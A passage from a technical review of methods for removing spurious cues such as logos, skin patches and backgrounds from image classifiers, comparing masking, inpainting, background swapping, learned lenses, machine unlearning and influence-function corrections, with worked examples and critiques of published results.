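Some pictures are still difficult to edit. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used LaMa to remove objects from photographs that already had outlines for every object. The procedure excluded pictures with more than ten objects, objects within 3.5% of the picture's edge, and any picture on which LaMa failed, among other difficult cases. These exclusions do little harm when building a set of edited examples. In mask-and-retrain, however,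 every skipped picture must either be deleted or keep its cue. Logos and watermarks are often near the edge, where this procedure excluded objects.

### When the mask becomes a cue

As with the grey boxes on the crates, a mask can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, derived a formula for this leak. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then the information that the filled picture gives about the class is

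I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

Here I(x′; C | M) is the information the picture gives about the class once the mask is known, and I(M; C) is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term, I(M; C | x′), is the information the mask would add to the filled picture. With a grey box this term is zero because the mask is visible in the picture, so all the mask's information about the class is available to the classifier. With an undetectable fill, I(M; C) and I(M; C | x′) cancel.

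It takes 0.47 bits of information on average to determine whether a picture shows a crate. Knowing whether the picture has a grey box provides 0.14 bits, exactly as much as knowing whether it had an emblem.

Rong and colleagues demonstrated the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made masks from the pixels that heatmap methods rated as most important, then trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. These masks follow the object that determines the label, so they reveal much more than a box over a logo would.

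In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered the lesions in 2,594 ISIC images with plain boxes, leaving only the surrounding skin, and trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign. In their 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of all training images. AUC here compares the scores of malignant and benign images.

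| What was done to the lesion | AUC with the original surroundings | AUC with the average image around it |
|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Blacked out along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Covered by a black box that fits it | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Covered by a box of at least 250 × 250 pixels (of 299 × 299) | 71.1% | 59.8% |

The 2019 results with boxes caused alarm because the classifiers did far better than chance without seeing the lesion. A control with completely black images scored 50%, which is chance. Bissoto and colleagues attributed the results mainly to cues in the surrounding skin, but noted that a fitted box also reveals the lesion's size, which doctors use in diagnosis. The last column separates the two explanations. If a box covers the whole lesion and the surroundings are the same in every picture, the images differ only in the box's size and position, which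 were apparently enough for an AUC of 67.0%.

In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) objected that the boxes hide the lesion's shape, and used masks that preserve it. When removing a logo, preserving its shape is a disadvantage because the classifier could then recognise the logo by its outline.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether their artificial skin had become a new cue by painting it over random areas of clean test images, and found little evidence that it had. The original classifier's sensitivity fell by 3.2 points, from 90.2% to 87.0%, while the retrained one's fell by 7.5 points, from 86.8% to 79.3%. Many of the largest changes came from fills that covered part of a lesion, but that should affect both classifiers. Only the retrained classifier had seen artificial skin in training, always on benign lesions,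 so it may have learned to treat the fill as weak evidence for "benign".

The results for benign pictures suggest the same thing, though less clearly. The original classifier recognised 78.8% of benign lesions after their patches had been painted out, compared with 53.7% of those photographed without a patch. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to appear beside more obviously harmless lesions. After retraining, however, the gap grew from 25 percentage points to 41. The fill could explain this, but so could any other property the patched photographs share.

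### Better fills and random masks

One response is to make the fill harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that a small network could identify nearly every pixel that had been replaced with a fixed colour. They instead estimated each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for those directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved a system of equations for all of them together. They added a little random noise to hide the regularity. The detector then made many more mistakes, though it still did better than it would with an ideal fill. The method is quick and needs no generative model, but a large filled hole would look blurred.

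Generative models fill masked areas more realistically, but they may put back what the mask removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that if someone masks a dog's snout, a generative model may paint another snout, because a snout is what most likely belongs there. A model trained on many crates bearing the emblem could restore the emblem in the same way. Nauta and colleagues avoided this by training their generative model only on images without patches.

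Even realistic fills can leave traces that a classifier could use. According to *DinoLizer* (2025), most current inpainting models compress the whole picture, fill the hole in the compressed version and then decode it. Decoding leaves traces across the whole picture, and generation leaves additional traces in the filled area. If only tagged pictures go through this process, the classifier could learn to recognise edited pictures from any part of the image. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask would restrict the traces to the filled area.

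Another option is to put masks on pictures of every class, so that the masks no longer predict the label. Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if the fill becomes a cue. For the crates, giving every class the same share would mean adding 3,596 boxes to other pictures, and some would cover part of the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that this kind of augmentation isn't enough to stop a model from relying on the shape of a mask. The random boxes would at least have to match the real ones in size, shape and position, or the network could tell them apart.

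Another option is to leave the area out instead of filling it. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, applies the mask at each layer of a convolutional network, so that the network processes only the visible part. With this method, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 70% even when half of each image was removed in small random squares. When the squares are filled with grey or black instead, ResNets often mistake the picture for a maze or a crossword. Vision transformers split a picture into pieces called tokens, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) drops the ones that cover the unwanted area. Both methods were designed for examining trained models, so they don't show whether a network trained on such images would learn to use the gaps.

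### Replacing the whole background

Replacing everything around the object avoids the need to find each cue separately. Bissoto and colleagues tested this in 2020 on "trap sets", in which the artefacts accompany opposite diagnoses in training and testing, so a classifier that relies on them does badly. For ResNet-18, a small network, replacing the background with the average image raised the AUC from 44.7% to 62.4%. For Inception-v4, a larger network, the AUC rose only from 52.6% to 55.8%. Hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so replacing the background doesn't remove them.

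Bissoto and colleagues also tried training the network on unedited images so that the artefacts are hard to detect in its internal features. With this method, ResNet-18 reached only 51.4% on the trap set. On dermatoscope photographs from the teaching atlas, however, the method raised its AUC from 72.2% to 76.0%, while replacing the background lowered it to 70.5%. They concluded that bias is best removed from a network's features. Their results are more mixed, because editing the images did better on the test designed to expose the shortcut.

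Recent methods swap backgrounds between classes, which is closer to balancing than to masking. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trains a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, using rough labels on a few hundred images. It then fills the hole left by each object and puts other objects in front of the completed backgrounds. The method works even if no training image contradicts the shortcut, as with the ISIC patches. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) uses a text-guided segmentation model to find the object and a diffusion model to combine it with elements from other classes. It uses the original classifier's predictions and heatmaps to discard poor results, then retrains that classifier. Both approaches suit watermarks and patches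 beside the object, but not marks on the object itself, because an emblem printed on a crate would move to the new background with the crate.

### A lens that learns what to erase

All of these methods need someone to specify either the cue or the object. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, try to avoid this by placing a "lens", a network that edits images, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a map A with values between 0 and 1 that selects the pixels to change, and another produces replacement pixels R. The edited image is

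I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I.

The classifier is trained to predict the label, while the lens is trained to make the classifier fail. Without a limit, the lens could erase the whole object, so training penalises it when the average of A exceeds ρ, a chosen share of the image. With ρ at 5%, the lens can edit up to 5% of the image without penalty. The method assumes that a shortcut is small and highly predictive, whereas the real object takes up more of the image.

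Müller and colleagues tested the lens on grey versions of ImageNet's goose and pelican pictures, adding either a logo or a text watermark as a cue. They measured accuracy on clean pictures and averaged it over three runs.

| Cue in the training data | Accuracy without the lens | Accuracy with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark across the whole picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

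With two classes, guessing gives about 50%, so the classifiers trained with a cue and no lens had learned almost nothing useful about the birds. The lens recovered most of the lost accuracy for the logo, with a margin of error of 9 points. It did much less for the watermark, which covers a larger area. The lens also needs a suitable ρ. In a test with small dots on CIFAR-10 pictures, the best value was about the share of the picture the dot covered, so the developer has to know roughly how big the cue is.

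These tests don't include inserting the logo into pictures of the wrong class, which could show whether the classifier still uses it. During training, once the lens had removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens stopped removing it and the cue returned. To prevent this cycle, Müller and colleagues also gave the classifier the unedited pictures. The classifier may therefore still rely on the logo in pictures that haven't passed through the lens.

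On real chest X-rays, the lens removed text and markers in the corners, and heatmaps shifted towards the lungs. No version of the test data without the markers existed, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

A lens can also erase parts of the object that the classifier should use. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) introduced the technique for networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, and its lenses removed the heads and feet of animals. Like many shortcuts, these are small and highly predictive, so someone still has to check what the lens removes.

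## A red patch on bird images: five correction methods compared

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* tests unlearning on a cue much like the patches in the skin-lesion photographs, and reports the closest available experiment to a comparison of unlearning and retraining on a logo. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal placed a red square of 8 × 8 pixels in the top-left corner of half the bird images in CIFAR-10's training data. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, so the square covers about 6% of each patched image. "Bird" is the target class, the patched birds are the forget set, and all the other images, including the clean birds, are the retain set.

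The patch appears only on bird images, so deleting the patched ones leaves no examples to determine how a retrained network responds to a patch. Clean birds still make up about 5% of the retain set, which should be enough for a network to learn what a bird looks like.

The original network, the baseline, was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Aylapuram and colleagues trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, for ten passes through the data. They compared delete-and-retrain with four methods that adjust the baseline and take less compute.

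### How the four adjustments work

Ordinary training works by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss depends on each weight and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way for the forget set. On its own this would soon ruin the network, so the update rule also includes a retain term:

θ ← θ + η ∇[L(forget set) − α·L(retain set)]

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and L for the cross-entropy loss. Aylapuram and colleagues set α to 1.

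Suppose the network's score for "bird" is the sum of a part due to the bird and a part due to the patch. Ascent lowers the total on patched birds. Lowering the part due to the bird would also raise the loss on clean birds, which the retain term penalizes, so the easiest change is to reduce the part due to the patch. But the process doesn't stop when that part reaches zero, because the loss on patched birds can still rise. If training continues, the patch may start to count as evidence against "bird".

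The balance between the two terms therefore matters a great deal. The cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%, and it has no upper limit, whereas the loss on the retain set can't fall below zero. Kurmanji and colleagues use a version of the rule called NegGrad+, which minimises

β·L(retain set) − (1 − β)·L(forget set).

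They found that training quickly diverged when β was small. In their larger experiments they set it to 0.9999, which gives the retain term 9,999 times the weight of the forget term. Aylapuram and colleagues set α to 1, which weights the two terms equally.

Aylapuram and colleagues attribute their rule to *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021), but that paper's method takes a single step. It uses only the gradient at the network's initial weights to estimate what the deleted example contributed to training, then reverses that contribution.

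Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, offer another way to protect the retain set. For weights that both sets depend on, they take the forget gradient g_f and remove the part that lies along the retain gradient g_r:

g = g_f − (⟨g_f, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

A small enough step along g raises the loss on the forget set and leaves the loss on the retain set almost unchanged. With the patched birds, this might remove some of what they share with clean birds and leave more of the patch. Vahedifar and colleagues tested the method on deleting classes, subclasses and individual examples, so its effect on a cue is unknown.

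Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the network can change. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k, where r is small. Aylapuram and colleagues used r = 8 in the network's final convolutional block. A typical layer there has about 2.4 million weights, while A and B have about 41,000 between them. Training adjusts only A and B to minimise L(retain set) − L(forget set), the same objective as in gradient ascent. A red square in a fixed corner is a simple pattern, so a small correction may cancel it without disturbing much else. The developer can remove A and B later to restore the original network.

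However, the study's general description of LoRA includes the forget term, while its description of the CIFAR-10 experiment mentions only fine-tuning on the retain set. If the experiment used no forget term, the method was just further training on data without patches.

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, trains a "student" network by comparing it with a "teacher". In their version, the teacher is the original network and the student starts as a copy of it. For an image x, d(x) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's predicted probabilities. It is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge. The student minimises

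(α/Nᵣ) Σ d(xᵣ) + (γ/Nᵣ) Σ ℓ(xᵣ) − (1/N_f) Σ d(x_f),

where r marks the Nᵣ retained images, f marks the N_f images to forget, and ℓ is the usual loss. The first two terms keep the student close to the teacher and accurate on the retain set. The last term drives it away from the teacher on the forget set, without specifying what it should predict there.

These goals conflict, and training on all of them at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and ends with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

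Aylapuram and colleagues used a different teacher, the network they had already retrained without the patched birds. This undermines the method's logic. The original method moves the student away from a faulty network on the images that made it faulty, but on those same images, their version moves the student away from the network they define as the ideal result.

The fourth method adapts a technique called fast model debiasing. It masks the patch in some images and fine-tunes the baseline on these images, with an extra loss that penalizes differences between the network's internal features with and without the patch.

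### What the five corrections achieved

Demographic parity compares how often a classifier assigns a given label to images in two groups, presumably those with and without the patch. The parity column shows how much each correction narrowed the baseline's gap, so a negative figure means the gap grew.

| Method | Accuracy on patched birds | Accuracy on the retain set | Test accuracy | Change in parity | Seconds |
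|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% | 87.4% | 85.5% | – | 552 |
| Delete-and-retrain | 14.1% | 83.1% | 75.7% | +83.28% | 210 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.3% | 85.8% | 78.3% | −9.46% | 266 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | 84.8% | 79.0% | +30.28% | 198 |
| SCRUB | 45.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% | +22.08% | 323 |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | 74.7% | 85.8% | 80.4% | −34.7% | 296 |

Aylapuram and colleagues conclude that small, targeted updates such as LoRA's work best against a localised cue. SCRUB kept nearly all of the baseline's test accuracy, but they judge that it corrected the bias too little. They think gradient ascent failed because the network found other cues tied to the patch, though they report no test of this.

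Their explanation for the counterfactual method is more convincing. They had only removed patches and never added any to other classes, so the absence of a patch could itself become a sign of a bird. Masks can become cues in a similar way.

Heatmaps of an example image support part of this account. The baseline relied heavily on the red patch, while the LoRA and SCRUB networks used features from the whole picture. The study gives one result per method without a margin of error, so small differences, such as the gap in test accuracy between LoRA and gradient ascent, may be due to chance.

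The methods ranked differently when the same researchers tried to correct a pose-related bias by making a classifier of 200 bird species forget photographs taken from far away. Gradient ascent improved parity by 93.75%, almost as much as retraining. LoRA barely reduced accuracy on the forget set and lowered test accuracy from 78.7% to 57.5%.

### Why low accuracy on patched birds isn't success

The study counts lower accuracy on the forget set as better unlearning. But a corrected classifier should still label a patched bird as a bird, just as it should label a crate with an emblem as a crate. The ideal accuracy on the forget set is therefore the accuracy on clean birds, which the study doesn't report. If that figure is anywhere near the overall test accuracy, all the methods except perhaps counterfactual fine-tuning lowered forget-set accuracy far too much.

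The 14.1% is unusual compared with results from ordinary unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained a ResNet without them. The retrained network still classified 70% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned the class from the others. Accuracy on the removed images was 30% after unlearning with SCRUB and 46% with NegGrad+. Both methods beat retraining by the paper's criterion for removing biases, under which more error is better. When the aim is to remove a cue, however, the lower accuracy counts as damage to the network's ability to recognise ordinary members of the class.

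*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions about images. Retrained models still answered 77–85% of the "forgotten" questions correctly, because some of the answers could be inferred from the retained data. Pushing the unlearned models' accuracy below that level moved them further from the retrained models.

Removing half of the birds is a larger change than removing 100 images, but the clean birds that remained should still have taught the retrained network to recognise far more than 14% of the removed birds. The patch may have confused the retrained network, which had never seen one. Unfamiliar patches may have had a similar effect in the skin-lesion study. The retrained network may also have become bad at recognising birds in general, which the other results suggest is at least part of the explanation.

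Birds make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a network that stopped recognising them would lose up to 10 points of test accuracy. The retrained network lost 9.8, and the parity figures are also consistent with it failing to recognise most birds. The study measures equalized odds too, which makes the same kind of comparison as parity but only among images with the same true label. On CIFAR-10, both measures changed by exactly the same percentage for every method, as they would if the study compared only patched birds with clean birds. In that case, retraining reduced the gap to 17% of its original size. The original gap can't have been more than 99.8 points, so the remaining gap was at most 17 points, and the retrained network recognised no more than 31% of clean birds. It would have come close to parity by failing on most birds, with or without a patch.

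It is unclear why retraining would have this effect. In places, the study describes the experiment as forgetting a whole class, so the retain set may have contained fewer clean birds than its description implies.

A parity figure also doesn't show which group has the higher accuracy. Suppose the baseline recognised 70% of clean birds, which would put patched birds about 30 points ahead. Gradient ascent widened the gap by 9.46%, to about 33 points in this example, and left accuracy on patched birds at 45.3%. Accuracy on clean birds would then be either 78% or 13%, and the two cases call for different repairs. At 78%, the patch would have become evidence against "bird", while at 13%, the network would have lost most of its ability to recognise birds and would still be relying on the patch.

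Even a change unrelated to the patch can lower accuracy on patched birds. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that a network can appear to have forgotten an entire class after changes to a few bias terms, the constants that the last layer adds to each class's score. Lowering the constant for "bird" would make the network miss more patched birds, but pasting a patch onto a picture would still raise the "bird" score by exactly as much as before.

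The study's combined score makes its ranking even harder to interpret. The score gives forgetting, privacy and speed a weight of 1 each, but accuracy and fairness only 0.25 each. The forgetting term is 1 minus the ratio of the unlearned network's accuracy on the forget set to the retrained network's. By this formula, a network that matches the retrained one scores zero, and LoRA scores 1 − 48.7/14.1, or about −2.5. The published overall scores for the four methods that need less compute than retraining lie between 0.38 and 0.50, so the researchers probably calculated the term differently.

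### Speed, and the comparison nobody ran

Only LoRA was faster than retraining, and it saved 12 seconds out of 210. SCRUB took 323 seconds and needed the retrained network as its teacher. Thudi and colleagues point out that anyone who has the retrained model can use it instead of an approximation.

The retraining time of 210 seconds is puzzling. The baseline and the retrained network each went through their data ten times, and the retain set is only about 5% smaller than the full training set, so retraining should have taken about 520 seconds. If 520 is closer to the true time, the other four methods were all faster than retraining, and LoRA took less than half as long.

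Neither figure is a good guide to networks trained end to end. Because the baseline's earlier layers were frozen, a developer could have passed each image through them once, stored the features and retrained the last layer in a small fraction of the time. Kurmanji and colleagues trained whole networks. On their comparable CIFAR-10 task, SCRUB was about seven times as fast as retraining, and NegGrad+ was about three times as fast.

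Training only the last layer also makes this shortcut unusually simple to correct. The ImageNet features were already in place before the network was trained on bird images with red patches, so everything it learned about the association is in the last layer, which has about 5,000 adjustable numbers (512 inputs times ten outputs). A network trained end to end could also develop features in its earlier layers that specifically detect the patch, and a method that works on the last layer might not affect them.

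Aylapuram and colleagues didn't include mask-and-retrain, which is the most important omission for a developer choosing between unlearning and masking. It would have been easy to add because the patch is always in the same corner, and they could have blanked out that corner in every training and test image. The blank square would have been equally common in every class, so it couldn't have become a new cue. Mask-and-retrain would also have kept all the birds in the training data, which would have shown how much of the loss after delete-and-retrain came from having fewer birds.

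The study doesn't report a cue-insertion test either, such as pasting the patch onto frogs and trucks, so we can't tell from the published figures whether LoRA, the study's preferred method, would pass one.

Even a good result on such a test would not show what remains inside the network. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned networks with several networks retrained without the forget set and found that measures based on predictions can overstate how much an unlearned network has forgotten, because its internal representations still differ systematically from those of the retrained networks. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, unlearning brought 132 of 170 otherwise sound models closer to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 of the 170 moved further from it in their internal activations. *An Illusion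 of Unlearning?* (2026) therefore measures accuracy both at the network's output and with simple classifiers trained on its internal features.

### Whether gradient ascent forgets the object or the cue

Gradient ascent can lower accuracy on patched birds by weakening the network's response to birds or its response to patches. Someone removing a shortcut wants to weaken only the response to patches. Kwon and colleagues studied which response weakens first, although their aim was to make the network forget an entire class.

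They trained a ResNet-50 on three datasets in which a picture's setting usually predicts its label. The first two were Waterbirds and BAR, which shows people performing actions in characteristic places, such as climbing on a cliff. For the third, Biased NICO++, they selected photographs so that each kind of animal mostly appeared in one setting, for example cows on grass and lizards on rock. They then chose a class at random and ran one pass of gradient ascent on all its training images, without using the retain set.

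In the chosen class, typical images have the usual background, so the shortcut gives the right answer, and untypical images have a different background. Kwon and colleagues tracked the loss on each group during unlearning. The loss stayed lower on the typical images, which means that the network resisted unlearning the examples it had learned most easily. On the untypical images, the loss rose much higher but also fell sharply at one stage, although gradient ascent was supposed to raise it. The network's accuracy on untypical images was higher after unlearning than before.

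To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier to predict the background from its internal features. The classifier did considerably worse after unlearning. They concluded that the network had mainly discarded information about the background rather than the class, and called this "shortcut unlearning". Their explanation is that nearly all the images to be forgotten share the same background, so the easiest way to raise the loss is to weaken the network's response to that background.

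Their results after unlearning are less clear-cut. For each method, they report the accuracy of the group the network still recognised better and the gap between the two groups. We can use these figures to work out each group's accuracy among the Waterbirds training images. The class average is always close to the higher figure, so that figure must belong to the larger group, the typical images.

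| Method | Typical images still recognised | Untypical images still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.4% | 7.2% |
| Random relabelling | 19.1% | 1.5% |
| SalUn, which edits the weights most relevant to the forget set | 38.1% | 17.4% |
| CUPID, the researchers' own method | 7.3% | 0% |
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 0% |

After gradient ascent, the network still recognised typical images five times as often as untypical ones. On test images, where the two groups were the same size, the gap was 43 points. A network that had lost the shortcut but could still recognise the class would recognise both groups about equally well. Gradient ascent may well have weakened the shortcut, as the linear classifier results suggest, but it left much of it in place and removed most of the network's ability to recognise the class. Accuracy on untypical images rose, but it must have started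 very low.

The other two datasets, BAR and Biased NICO++, are less useful for checking this. Kwon and colleagues describe all three test sets as evenly split between typical and untypical images, but the gradient ascent averages on these two only make sense if almost all the images were typical.

### A remedy that could work in reverse

Kwon and colleagues want the network to forget the class, so they treat shortcut unlearning as a failure. Their three-stage remedy, CUPID, is meant to separate what the network has learned about the object from what it has learned about the cue, without labels for either.

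1. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on one image, and record the increase. This is the image's sharpness. Images that the network classifies by a well-learned shortcut tend to have low sharpness. The 5% of the forget set with the highest sharpness become the "causal" group, and the rest become the "bias" group.
2. For each weight θᵢ, calculate ½·θᵢ²·Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the causal group. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. The half of the weights with the highest values form the "causal pathway".
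3. Split the forget gradient into a part that lies along the causal group's average gradient and a remainder. Apply the first part to the causal pathway, with more weight for sharper images, and the remainder to the other weights.

The first stage can only separate the groups roughly. If 0.5% of a class is untypical, as in BAR and Biased NICO++, at most a tenth of the images in the causal group can be untypical. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the group is mixed, and found that a smaller, purer group worked less well.

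CUPID nevertheless erased the chosen class more thoroughly than the other approximate methods did on all three datasets. On BAR's test images, accuracy on that class fell to 3.8% with CUPID and 30.3% with gradient ascent. Accuracy on the other classes was 88.2% with CUPID, compared with 90.6% with gradient ascent.

A developer removing a logo shortcut wants the reverse, a network that forgets the cue and still recognises the object. In principle, she could apply only the remainder from the third stage, which should mostly concern the shortcut. Kwon and colleagues tested this variant to see what each part of CUPID contributed. It reduced the gap between the two groups on the Waterbirds test images only from 36 to 30 points, so reversing the method doesn't seem to be enough to remove a shortcut.

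The patched birds may be a more favourable case. Kwon and colleagues placed every image of the class in the forget set, so nothing protected the network's knowledge of the object. Here the clean birds remain in the retain set, and a retain term penalises any update that makes the network worse at recognising them. The easiest change is then for the network to stop relying on the patch. This makes the poor parity after gradient ascent in Aylapuram and colleagues' experiment surprising, unless the ascent ran too long and turned the patch into evidence against "bird".

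Stopping earlier might prevent that. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step called rewinding to SCRUB. They save a copy of the network after each pass and measure the final network's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set. They then choose the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. A developer removing a cue could save the same copies and, among those that still recognise clean birds, choose the one whose predictions change least when she adds the patch to held-out images of every class. She would need some test images and a copy of the patch, but no retrained network. Neither Aylapuram and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues tried this.

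## Correcting a classifier with a small set of altered images

A developer who pastes the patch onto held-out images to test a network can also use those images to correct it. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as fast model debiasing. The method changes the cue in a small set of images without changing the object, then uses the resulting pairs to adjust the trained network in a single step. This needs far less editing than masking the cue in every training image, and it doesn't require a list of the tagged images. An adapted version did badly on the red patch, possibly because it removed patches without adding any.

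### From measuring the bias to removing it

The first step measures how much the cue matters. Each pair consists of an image cᵢ and a copy c̄ᵢ in which only the cue differs. The bias is the average difference between the network's predictions for the two:

B = (1/m) Σ |P(ŷ | cᵢ) − P(ŷ | c̄ᵢ)|

Here m is the number of pairs and P(ŷ | cᵢ) is the probability of the predicted label. B is 0 if the cue makes no difference and 1 if it decides every prediction. The measure is close to a cue-insertion test, but the absolute value hides the direction of the effect. An emblem that counted against "crate" would give the same B as one that counted equally in its favour.

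The second step estimates how much each training image contributed to the bias. Retraining without each image in turn would answer this, but it would take thousands of training runs. An *influence function* estimates the answer from the finished network, using the Hessian and ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on training image z. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, the other images hold the weights in place, and removing one image moves them only a little. The estimated change in the weights after removing z is H⁻¹∇L(z), so the estimated change in bias is

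ΔB ≈ ∇B · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Chen and colleagues call an image harmful if removing it would lower the bias, and helpful if removing it would raise the bias.

The third step changes the weights. The simplest version adds H⁻¹∇L(z) for each of the most harmful images, which approximates retraining without them. This is a Newton-type update because it divides the slope by the curvature, where gradient descent would take many small steps. The version behind most of the published results uses only the pairs:

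θ ← θ + Σ H⁻¹[∇L(cᵢ) − ∇L(c̄ᵢ)]

In this formula, the cue in cᵢ agrees with the shortcut, the cue in c̄ᵢ contradicts it, and both images keep their true label. The update raises the loss on cᵢ and lowers it on c̄ᵢ.

This version has no forget set and doesn't need the second step. On the simple task of telling coloured 3s from 8s with a linear classifier, forgetting harmful training images raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% in 37 seconds, while using the pairs raised it to 90.4% in 0.06 seconds.

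### An example with two weights

Suppose a classifier gives each picture the score w·planks + v·emblem, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A score near 1 means "crate" and one near 0 means something else. The training set contains two crates with an emblem, one clean crate and some clean barrels. Training minimises the sum of ½(score − label)² over the images, plus a penalty of ½(w² + v²) that keeps the weights small. The best weights are w = 0.625 and v = 0.25. Pasting an emblem onto a barrel therefore raises its score from 0 to 0.25, and B is 0.25 for any set of pairs.

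The Hessian and its inverse are

H = [4 2; 2 3] and H⁻¹ = ⅛·[3 −2; −2 4],

with a semicolon between rows. A tagged crate scores 0.875, just below its label of 1, so its gradient is (−0.125, −0.125). Multiplying by H⁻¹ predicts that removing it would lower v by 0.031. The same calculation for the clean crate predicts a rise of 0.094, so the clean crate is helpful and the tagged crates are harmful. Retraining gives changes of −0.05 and +0.15. The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small because each image is a large part of such a tiny training set.

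In the paired update, c is a tagged crate and c̄ is the same crate without its emblem. One pair changes the weights by (+0.125, −0.125), which halves the bias. The table shows the effect of using one pair for each tagged crate.

| Correction | w (planks) | v (emblem) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| One-step forgetting of both tagged crates | 0.594 | 0.188 |
| Delete-and-retrain | 0.5 | 0 |
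| One-step update with two pairs | 0.875 | 0 |
| Mask-and-retrain, with a perfect fill | 0.75 | 0 |

One-step forgetting leaves three quarters of the shortcut in place. The Hessian still reflects a training set with two emblems in it, so it overstates how firmly v would be fixed without them. The two pairs remove the shortcut and strengthen the classifier's response to planks, but a third identical pair would lower v to −0.125 and turn the emblem into evidence against "crate". The developer therefore has to check the bias after the update and adjust the number of pairs or the size of the step.

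### Results on coloured digits and faces

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. They trained a network with three hidden layers, then corrected the about 1,000 weights in its last layer with 5,000 recoloured digits. They also trained ResNet-18 to judge whether people in face photographs are blond or "attractive", with gender as the shortcut, and corrected its last layer with 200 samples.

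The table compares the results with methods that retrain a network using a loss designed for biased data. These are ReBias for the digits and group DRO for the faces. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' paper, concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Retrained | Corrected with pairs | Retraining time | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.5% in their usual colour | Accuracy | 38.6% | 71.2% | 71.7% | 1,799 s | 59 s |
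| Digits, 99% | Accuracy | 51.3% | 80.4% | 80.0% | 1,658 s | 48 s |
| Digits, 95% | Accuracy | 77.6% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 1,714 s | 56 s |
| Blond hair | Worst-group accuracy | 47.4% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 28,860 s | 191 s |
| "Attractive" | Worst-group accuracy | 40.6% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 30,540 s | 187 s |

The correction matched retraining on the digits and beat it on the faces, where it took about three minutes compared with eight hours for retraining. Average accuracy for blond hair fell only from 94.9% to 93.4%. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate accuracy for digits in unusual colours. However, the uncorrected network's overall accuracy was 38.6%, so most of the test digits probably had unusual colours, which makes overall accuracy a reasonable substitute.

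The correction was less complete than the accuracy figures suggest. With 99.5% of the digits in their usual colour, B fell from 0.59 to 0.30, so changing a digit's colour still had about half its original effect. For blond hair, B fell from 0.42 to 0.07.

The comparison with retraining also favours the correction, because its image pairs contain information that the retrained networks never had. In a training set of 50,000 digits with 99.5% in their usual colour, only 250 contradict the shortcut. The correction used up to 5,000 that contradict it, made from images split off from the test set. Ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer on the same images might have worked as well, and without that comparison the improvement can't be attributed to the Newton-type update. Chen and colleagues also did not recolour the whole training set and retrain, which would be the equivalent of mask-and-retrain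 or balance-and-retrain.

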